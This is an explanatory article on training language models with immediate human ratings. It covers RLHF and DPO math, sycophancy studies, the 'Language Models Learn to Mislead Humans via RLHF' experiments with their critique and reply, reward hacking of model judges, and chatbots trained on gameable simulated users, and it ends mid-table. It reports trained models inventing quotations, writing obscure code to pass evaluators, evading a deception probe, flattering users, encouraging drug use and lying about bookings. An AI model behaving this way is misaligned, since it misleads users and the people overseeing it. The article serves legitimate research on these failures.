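# Immediate human ratings as proxies for downstream consequences in language model training

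## How a rating given at once becomes a training signal

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. That alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further, much of the time using people's judgments of its responses. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge responses and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they judged well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that RLHF had become the main way of finetuning language models before release.

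People usually give these judgments as soon as they have read the response, before anyone has kept the code running for a month, lived with the purchase, or had the difficult conversation that the chatbot recommended. A response's downstream outcome is what happens later because of it. Developers seldom observe this outcome, so they use the immediate rating as a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the one that matters.

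A proxy can be poor from the start, or it can be quite good until someone trains a model to maximize it. Evidence for one problem is not evidence for the other, and only evidence from a real product can show whether either has made that product worse for its users.

### From comparison to reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, screened them and gave them detailed written instructions. The contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response, which may not be good because both responses in a pair can be wrong.

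No person could judge every response that a training run produces. So a second model, the reward model, learns to predict human judgments, and its predictions stand in for people from then on. It gives each response a number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

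where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Only the difference counts: add ten to both rewards and the prediction stays the same. A high reward therefore means that people would tend to pick this response over the alternatives, and nothing more absolute than that. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the choices that people actually made come out as likely as possible under the formula.

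OpenAI's reward models fit its labelers' ratings only loosely. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the models predicted about 72% of the choices made by labelers whose judgments they had trained on and about 70% of those made by other labelers.

The next step is to train the language model itself, which researchers call the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing responses. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the InstructGPT setup, each round ends after one prompt, one response and one score. The horizon, which is how far ahead the rewards extend, is therefore a single response, and nothing the customer does with the answer afterwards affects the reward.

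If training maximized reward alone, the policy could produce odd text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model.

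It is possible to work out exactly which policy this goal favors. At the optimum there is nothing to gain by moving a little probability from one response to another. That can only be true if the reward minus β × log(new probability / old probability) comes out the same for every response. Rearranged, this gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

with a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response that the starting model never gives stays at zero. A rare one can become common very quickly, because the reward sits inside an exponential.

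Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to eliminate the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, adjusts the policy directly on pairs of winning and losing responses. It aims at the same optimum and starts from the same human judgments, so it does not correct faults in those judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still calls the version with a reward model standard.

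When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly instead of using human ratings. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call the remaining tasks "fuzzy", meaning that nobody can easily and objectively verify them. The reward for these tasks still depends on somebody's opinion.

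### Annotators and users

Ratings come from annotators and users. Companies pay annotators to judge responses, usually under written guidelines. Users give feedback when they click a thumbs up, choose between two answers shown side by side, react with an emoji, or continue the chat.

Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that a small contract with a data vendor for annotator feedback might cost $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, and that buyers should expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. Products can also collect feedback from users during ordinary use. Lambert notes that some companies train on this feedback, while others use it only to compare models.

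Neither annotators nor users know the outcome when they rate an answer. Annotators never find out, and users often do, but only after giving the rating. OpenAI's labelers judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a labeler may misread what the user wanted. Users also have a stake that annotators lack, since someone who asks whether their business plan is any good would like to hear that it is. Lambert relays a question inspired by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the answer. The concern is sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

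### Where a rating and an outcome part ways

Sometimes the rater cannot check the answer in time. Casper and colleagues point out that annotators are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to hurry. But more time does not always help. Casper and colleagues also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

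In other cases the rater cannot see what the system did. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which introduced a training method developed with DeepMind. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the one closer to the goal. About 900 such choices were enough to teach a backflip. But a robot that was meant to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The repair was easy because somebody had noticed the trick and knew what information was missing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, training on partial observations is guaranteed to produce policies that inflate their apparent performance,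 overjustify their behavior, or both.

Much advice turns out to be right or wrong only after the rater has read it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the rater therefore has to predict the outcome, and that the response can influence the prediction. OpenAI encountered this problem early. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They asked instead about things visible in the text, such as violent content. This probably made the labels more reliable, but it also made them a less direct measure of consequences.

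*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much people revise their ratings of chatbot conversations after some time has passed. A browser extension asked people to rate a conversation immediately and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Eight people used it for two weeks and produced 71 conversations with both ratings. Trust changed in 40 of these conversations and fell in 32 of those. One participant, a realtor, had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, one of whom replied that the policy had been repealed. Hardly any other studies have collected a second rating, but this evidence is thin because trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant shift (p = 0.045), most of the conversations concerned homework, and a related email does not prove that anyone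 had acted on the advice.

Finally, a response can change the standards of the person who rates it, which is a different problem from that person forecasting its consequences wrongly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes this precise by comparing how a person's preferences develop when the system acts with how they would have developed had it done nothing. If the two differ, the system has influenced the reward. If every policy that is optimal under an objective has this effect, the objective creates an incentive to influence people, whether or not anyone intended it.

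### Sycophancy in the ratings themselves

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence that ratings can favor the wrong answer. Sharma, Tong and their colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, took 15,000 pairs of responses that crowdworkers had compared for an Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, and tested which features predicted the winner. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

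A second experiment compared truthful responses to 266 common misconceptions with persuasive responses that agreed with the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic response to a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic response, which was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a related reward model, while the correction gave no explanation. The reward model usually preferred a truthful answer that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic one 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

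Training had mixed effects on this tendency. Some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. When the researchers instead sampled up to 32 responses and kept the one the reward model scored highest, two forms of sycophancy decreased. Optimizing harder for imperfect ratings therefore did not always increase sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later tested how general this preference for agreement is in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They graded responses in three datasets by how far each agreed with the user, and separated cases where agreement was warranted from those where it was not. Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. In the crowdworker data that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5%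 of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

The averages hide differences between the datasets. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or other people, the gap was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's users, 3.4 among the crowdworkers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The gap also grew with the stakes in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 points to 16.3, but shrank among the crowdworkers. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of rating answers to one's own questions. But it fits the suspicion behind Schulman's question, and it is a reason not to assume that findings about paid annotators also apply to thumbs-up ratings.

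### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about a damp wall. The starting model has four possible responses. A is vague, B is decent, and C explains how to find the leak. D confidently recommends a sealant that leaves the wall looking dry by evening but traps the water behind it. The numbers below are invented. Suppose also that the reward model predicts ratings perfectly, so that reward and rating are equal.

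| | Rating | Outcome | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 33% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| B | 3 | 4 | 33% | 23% | 10% | 0.1% |
| C | 4 | 6 | 33% | 63% | 73% | 18% |
| D | 5 | −3 | 1% | 5% | 16% | 82% |
| Mean rating | | | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Mean outcome | | | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 | −1.4 |

Before training, the rating looks like a good proxy because its correlation with the outcome is about 0.8 across the responses the model actually gives. Someone who checked 50 of these responses at random would have a 60% chance of not seeing D.

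Mild training, with β = 1, moves the policy away from A and toward C and raises the mean outcome from 3.9 to 4.7. With β = 0.5, the mean outcome is 4.3, which is still better than at the start but past the best point. With β = 0.2, the mean rating rises to 4.8 while the mean outcome falls to −1.4.

D's rating is one point above C's, so under the formula for the optimum, training multiplies the ratio of D's frequency to C's by exp(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5 and 148 when β is 0.2. D begins at one thirty-third of C's frequency, so when β is 0.2 it ends up more than four times as common as C.

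More ratings would not have helped, because the existing ones accurately reflected which responses people prefer on reading them. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of people would pick D over C. The correlation was also accurate for the starting model, but weighting the four responses equally changes it to about −0.4. A correlation between ratings and outcomes always depends on how often the model gives each response, which training is meant to change.

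The example uses numbers chosen to produce this result. If D had an outcome of 7, the strongest training would also be the best. In practice, the outcome of training depends on whether responses like D exist, how often the starting model gives them and how strongly the developer trains the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, similarly treats divergence between proxy and target as a possibility to measure and does not assume that stronger optimization must cause it.

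The rise and fall does occur in real training, at least when a stronger judge scores what a weaker one rewards. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, with the same model as the grader and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 in place of the human expert. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps. Even stopping at the peak gave only 8% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. In a second task, where a stronger model wrote plans for experiments, the figure was 39%. These runs show a policy exploiting its reward model's errors, but because the expert also judged only the text, they don't test what happens when the expert's own first impression is wrong, which is D's case.

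### The worry about short horizons

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the concern in *Position*, a position paper at ICML, a machine learning conference. They argue that training on single-session preferences favors replies that feel supportive in the moment, and that this matters more now that people ask chatbots about their relationships and hard decisions. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. It is fine to reply once that the other person is probably just busy, but repeating this over weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Ratings of single replies would not reflect that effect.

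Anderson and colleagues see a credit-assignment problem in rewarding later outcomes. If someone is worse off after two months of conversations, it is hard to say which replies were responsible. Feedback on distant results is sparse and noisy, while a rating arrives with every response, so models tend to be trained on ratings. They suggest asking volunteers again after days or weeks, using the answers at first only to evaluate models and later, where the measures prove valid, to train them. A more demanding option is to have people compare whole conversations by how they ended.

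They ask only for at least one widely accessible mode, optimized for long-term well-being, that users would choose for themselves. They accept that immediate preference remains a reasonable target for summarization, retrieval and coding. They also consider the objections that most users may want what the present method gives them and find the alternative preachy, that following up with people could turn into surveillance, and that somebody has to decide what counts as well-being. In response, they propose keeping the mode optional, the data collection minimal and the objective public, though they admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

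Anderson and colleagues' argument about incentives is stronger than some of their evidence. They rely partly on press reports of users who became delusional while a chatbot encouraged them. These reports can establish that the conversations happened, but not that training on ratings caused them, because a model might pick up the same habits from the text it was first trained on. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning had begun.

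## Timed evaluators judging answers and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training widens the gap between human ratings and correctness. The researchers trained small models with feedback that imitated human judgment. They then gave paid evaluators limited time to judge outputs from before and after training, and compared the judgments with an answer key. People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, even though those outputs were hardly more correct. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025, and other researchers have cited it as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Three researchers who had tried to build on its code then argued that errors in the training setup may explain much of the effect.

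Wen and colleagues call the behavior U-Sophistry. The U stands for "unintended," meaning that the developers did not prompt the model to deceive, fine-tune it on deceptive examples or deliberately reward deception. Earlier experiments had mostly produced I-Sophistry, their term for behavior that researchers induce deliberately, for example by fine-tuning a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Much of the later dispute is about which of the two terms fits the experiment.

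### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer wants, here correctness. The human reward is the judgment of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that judgment, usually a reward model. They hypothesize that a policy learns to exploit faults in the training reward, and that the same tricks then work on people because those faults came from human judgment. Such tricks do not always transfer to people. An earlier summarization model, rewarded for overlap with reference summaries, wrote barely readable summaries that would not have fooled anyone.

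The researchers chose two datasets with answer keys. QuALITY contains questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS contains difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

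The study uses these answer keys, or gold labels, in place of downstream outcomes, but they don't depend on anything that happens after the rating. The key for QuALITY comes from three to five people who answered each question without a time limit, so the comparison is between quick and slow human judgment. Passing 34 tests is closer to what a programmer cares about, but it doesn't show that the code will keep working for a month. In both tasks, a person with enough time could have reached the right verdict before giving a rating. The study therefore tests how well people check a response under time pressure, not whether they can foresee how advice will turn out.

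For question answering, the researchers started with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and fine-tuned it on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they started with DeepSeek-Coder, also with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 2,148 correct solutions. They then trained both models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Training for question answering used one of two reward models. The task-specific model was fitted to 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study of AI debate, and the general model to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

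There were too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept them simple, so Wen and colleagues gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it. This rule approximated the hurried evaluators' verdicts fairly well. Their verdicts correlated with the rule at 0.59, with one another at 0.63, and with true correctness at 0.49. But the researchers wrote the rule themselves, so the programming experiment is RLHF only in a loose sense.

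### The human study

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through the freelancing site Upwork and 20 programmers, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering. After a training phase they kept 35 readers and 10 programmers. They dropped readers who agreed blindly with the model's arguments, and programmers who were careless or submitted evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, both before and after reinforcement learning. They did not know which version had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

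Readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument. Most people would need more than ten minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so the readers could check only parts of it. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, while programmers earned between $1 and $9 depending on whether they were right and how confident they were. These payments gave both groups much more reason to look for mistakes than someone has when clicking a thumbs up in a chatbot.

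Every evaluator used a five-step scale to report their confidence that the output was correct. Confidence above 50% counted as approval, and "unsure" counted as disapproval. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved.

| Task and training reward | Approval | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
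| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. It fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards shape policies, cites this figure as evidence of a "performance illusion" in standard RLHF.

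The "before" columns show that ratings and correctness diverged even before reinforcement learning, when evaluators were wrong about 31% to 43% of the time. Training increased their error rate, and with the task-specific reward model they were wrong more than half the time.

Approval in that setup rose by only 6 points, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24. Since the share of correct answers stayed almost flat at around half, evaluators must also have accepted correct answers less often. The arguments therefore became a worse guide to which answers were right, not just more persuasive.

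The false positive rates are less precise than reporting them to one decimal place implies, because Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which their sampling method limits to about 100 per setup. Both question-answering rows start from the same model, but their starting rates are 41.0% and 46.7%, depending on which wrong answers and evaluators were included. The increases of about 24 points are still much larger than this difference.

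The researchers also checked whether a few gullible people had produced the result. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and 90% (nine out of ten people) in programming. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, so the programming result is barely below the usual 0.05 threshold. People had not stopped trying, either. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

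A further experiment based the reward on the answer key instead of on imitated human judgment. On 160 of the questions, correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than before. This control is somewhat ambiguous for question answering, because rewarding only the chosen option did not train the model to improve its arguments, and evaluators often marked unconvincing arguments as "unsure". The programming control is less ambiguous because it changed only how many tests a program had to pass. With that change, evaluators became both more confident and better calibrated.

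### How wrong outputs got past people

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. One question asked what redirecting funds toward open access journals could lead to. The starting model supported the wrong option with loose reasoning about costs and subscriptions, while the trained model supported it with a long supposed quotation that included named economists and dollar figures. An evaluator agreed with the trained model, writing that the statement and statistics in the article showed the answer was correct.

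Wen and colleagues also found subtler techniques. The trained model picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. It also stayed consistent, whereas the starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model's causal errors were harder to spot than the starting model's crude ones.

Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, evaluators accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, but recognized that the starting model's program, which passed 58.3%, was wrong. The starting model had put its logic in a separate function, where the mistake was easy to see, while the trained model had written nested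 loops that were hard to follow.

The same pattern held more generally: incorrect programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They were also less likely to contain the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The trained model mainly led evaluators to rate wrong programs as correct with 75% confidence, while those judging answers to questions often reached 100%.

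The researchers then tried to detect wrong programs using a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. This kind of probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two-test reward. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which calls this study the closest prior result to its own, interprets such a failure as showing only that a probe does not transfer from one task to another, and says the model may still represent the problem internally in some other way. The model may also have represented little about the problem, because a model that learned only whether its programs passed two easy tests would not need to represent which of them would fail the harder ones.

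### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had set out to extend the experiment to feedback from AI. They doubt that the experiment reveals much about how often ordinary training on annotator feedback leads models to mislead people, though they accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to do so. Carroll had co-authored the study by Williams and colleagues that demonstrates this incentive with simulated users.

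They reran question answering with the general reward model and at first reproduced the original result, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions, which the original team had not known. If the correct options are evenly divided between A and B, a model that always answers B will be right half the time.

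Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the length of the stories. The training code kept only 482 tokens of text, about a tenth of the average passage. Llama 2's own limit of 4,096 tokens made some cutting unavoidable, but much less than this. Given the full and shortened versions, GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set no longer settled the question. This is a model's estimate, but GPT-4o answered 95% of the same questions correctly when it had the full story.

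The reward model had even less information than the policy. It received the question, the two options and the policy's response, but no part of the story. This was true both when the task-specific reward model was trained on human verdicts and when either reward model scored the policy during reinforcement learning. A reward model could therefore measure whether an argument sounded convincing, but could not check it against the story. Since the policy usually lacked the information to answer correctly, training could do little more than make its arguments sound better.

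Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper mentions neither feature. They are right about the shortened stories. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy part of it. A reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

### Repairing the setup

Chandna and colleagues then made several changes at once. They replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can take in far longer texts, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt and had the policy reason before answering, where the original had asked for the answer first. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together. They report that accuracy rose from 49% before reinforcement learning to 72% after it, whereas in the original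 it went from about 52% to about 50%.

To isolate the effect of the missing context, they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, while keeping Llama 3.1 and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking, in the sense of reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return.

This result suggests that the original finding depended on details such as the choice of model or the wording of the prompts, which is how Chandna and colleagues interpret it. But it also contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing context. If missing context had been sufficient, restoring the fault should have restored the hacking. The older model or the older prompts must also have contributed, but Chandna and colleagues did not run the experiment that would have separated the two.

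The new prompts are a plausible explanation. They described a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and instructed the reward model not to trust the unverified ones. Invented quotations were among the original model's most effective techniques, so this change may have greatly reduced the reward for using them, whether or not the reward model had access to the story.

Accuracy in the original fell by only about two points and was close to chance throughout. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at 50% would not meet the critics' definition of reward hacking, but it would still gain approval without becoming more correct, which is what Wen and colleagues had reported. The ablation is therefore weak evidence that the problem disappeared. The comparison with the full-story run is much stronger evidence that a model will learn to answer correctly when it has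 the text it needs and a reward model that can check its answers.

The critique has clear limits, most of which it acknowledges. The critics tested only one of the three setups, partly because each run with full stories took eight high-end GPUs about three days. They did not repeat the human study, reasoning that a policy must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people in the same way. The original paper also describes the process this way. However, the repaired model still got about 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody knows how often a reader with three minutes would have accepted those answers.

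Chandna and colleagues checked the programming task only lightly. The training code limited problem statements to 384 tokens, which truncated about 30% of them, and limited programs to the same length. They suggest that the limit on programs could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, and that incomplete problem statements could have encouraged complicated code to cover cases the model could not see. They did not retrain the programming model to test this, and in their original post they said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

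### The reply from the original team

Chandna and colleagues posted the critique on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025, with a response from the original team, who stand by their claim. The team describes the work as a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers build with a particular flaw in order to study it. They say they designed the faults in the reward but not the deception of human evaluators, because no prompt, training example or reward explicitly called for it. They argue that any reward based on human preferences can be exploited, and that using one should not automatically count as eliciting misbehavior. They also call intentionality a spectrum and accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

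This is a reasonable description of the experiment, but the paper presented it differently. It said that U-Sophistry "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted this with earlier work that used rewards designed to be exploited. A reader who knew about the hidden stories would probably have placed the question-answering experiment closer to that earlier work.

On truncation, the original team replied that popular reinforcement learning software often shortens inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories have it. A developer could therefore plausibly make this mistake by accident. It would be easy to spot in a two-option task with an answer key, because accuracy would be stuck at 50%, but a developer who has only ratings would see them improve and might never look for the cause.

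They argued that hiding the story from the reward model simulated realistic supervision, since people in a hurry cannot check every answer against a long article. Earlier studies of debate between AI systems had also kept the text from the judges, but as Chandna and colleagues point out, those judges had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The comparison with hurried people is also imperfect, because the readers in the human study could search the passage for a suspicious quotation, which made them better checkers than the reward model that was supposed to imitate them.

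### How much survives

Nobody has challenged the question-answering finding that paid readers, with the passage in front of them, accepted wrong answers far more often after the model was trained. The reward model could not see the passage, yet the arguments it shaped convinced people who could. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. If developers give the relevant text to both the reward model and the model being trained, this evidence gives them no reason to expect the same outcome. The one attempt to train that way produced a more accurate model.

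The programming result is more reliable. The model saw about 70% of problem statements in full, and the reward came from running the code, so the model had the information to improve and some reward for doing so. The length limit may account for part of the dense style. But if the control experiment used the same limit, as seems likely, the limit cannot explain why training on the full set of tests misled people so much less.

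The programming experiment's weaknesses are its small number of evaluators and its artificial reward. The model learned to pass two easy tests, and its programs then passed the easy tests that evaluators wrote. This is a real danger wherever people check programs this lightly. But a developer with 34 tests for a problem would normally reward a program for passing all of them, and doing so largely avoided the effect in the control.

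Both experiments used small models in a laboratory, so neither is evidence that a deployed product has become more misleading. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the skill of the evaluators, so it is unclear whether doubling the time would have removed most of the errors or hardly any.

### Later experiments with model judges

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study, with or without the corrections. The closest later experiments use a language model as the judge, which costs less and shows whether the pattern can occur when the judge has all the necessary information.

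Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions with access to the full problem and written solution, which avoided the main fault in the QuALITY experiment. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then declined, while the reward kept increasing. The judge's verdicts also became less and less related to whether the answers were correct.

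The researchers slowed this decline by adding a critic, a second copy of the model that wrote a short critique arguing against each solution. The judge read the critique before deciding. Accuracy then peaked at about 75% and held up for much longer. When the reward came from the answer key, the peak was about 77%. In early trials with no length limit, the critic won on almost every prompt by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words.

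*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports similar behavior in much smaller models working on simple arithmetic problems. In one example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to add 5, 8 and 28 and gave 31 instead of 41. Its explanation was fluent, and the strongest judge in the study accepted the answer. Late in training, that judge accepted about half of wrong answers, and the weaker judges accepted between 76% and 99%.

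That study includes the same kind of control as the original one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed flat when the researchers rewarded it for the judge's approval, but rose by about 5 points when they rewarded it for correct answers. So the model was capable of improving, but training it for the judge's approval did not achieve this. An even smaller model showed no clear difference between the two rewards.

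## Simulated users who can be manipulated into approval

Wen and colleagues studied paid evaluators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues instead trained small chatbots on ratings from simulated users, which are language models prompted to react as a user might. The chatbots learned to encourage drug use, lie about bookings and agree with extreme political views, because the simulated users rated such replies highly. When only 2% of the users could be manipulated into giving high ratings, a chatbot learned to treat them differently from the rest.

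The researchers call a user "gameable" if harmful replies can get positive feedback from that user. They built such users deliberately, so they assume that ratings and outcomes diverge and study how training affects the model in that case.

### Learning from a thumbs up

RLHF and DPO usually need comparisons between responses, but users seldom provide more than a thumbs up or down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from such ratings. It needs only a prompt, a response and a label marking the response as desirable or undesirable.

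The name comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people compare an outcome with a reference point and are more sensitive to losses than to gains. KTO applies the same idea to the probability of a response. As *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) summarizes the method, it first calculates

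r = log(new probability / old probability)

where the old probability comes from the model before training. It then gives each example a value:

desirable response: λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

undesirable response: λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the new model's responses. The two λ values set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. Training raises the total value, so it makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely, relative to the reference point.

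The curve flattens at both ends. Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1. With λ = 1 and z₀ = 0, a desirable response that is as likely as before (r = 0) has a value of 0.5. The value rises to 0.73 when r is 10, but only to 0.88 when r is 20. Small changes in token probabilities can produce values of r this large in a long response, because the response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

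In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed DPO, even though its training data didn't show which of two responses was preferred. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. This makes it attractive to a company with a lot of thumbs-up data.

### The training loop

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that its developer, Meta, had already trained to behave safely. They then repeated four steps:

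1. The current model talks to simulated users.
2. A second language model rates each reply from the user's point of view.
3. The researchers keep the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as desirable examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as undesirable ones.
4. One round of KTO on these examples produces the next model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for the conversations. In most settings the simulated user was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the researchers used GPT-4o-mini for action advice because Llama's reactions there were not realistic enough. The simulator rated replies from 1 to 10, and the final rating was an average weighted by the probability it gave each score. For example, a 60% probability of an 8 and 40% of a 9 produced a rating of 8.4. The researchers had tried asking for a thumbs up or down directly, but real users give feedback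 only occasionally, and the simulators were bad at imitating that.

Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers then examined the version with the highest rating, since a developer would probably release that one.

They do not think KTO itself caused the results. An earlier version of the loop trained the model to imitate only the best-rated conversations and led to similar behavior, though more slowly and less reliably. Harmful behavior also increased in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

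### Four kinds of conversation

In the first experiments every user was gameable. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

| Setting | Replies per conversation | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
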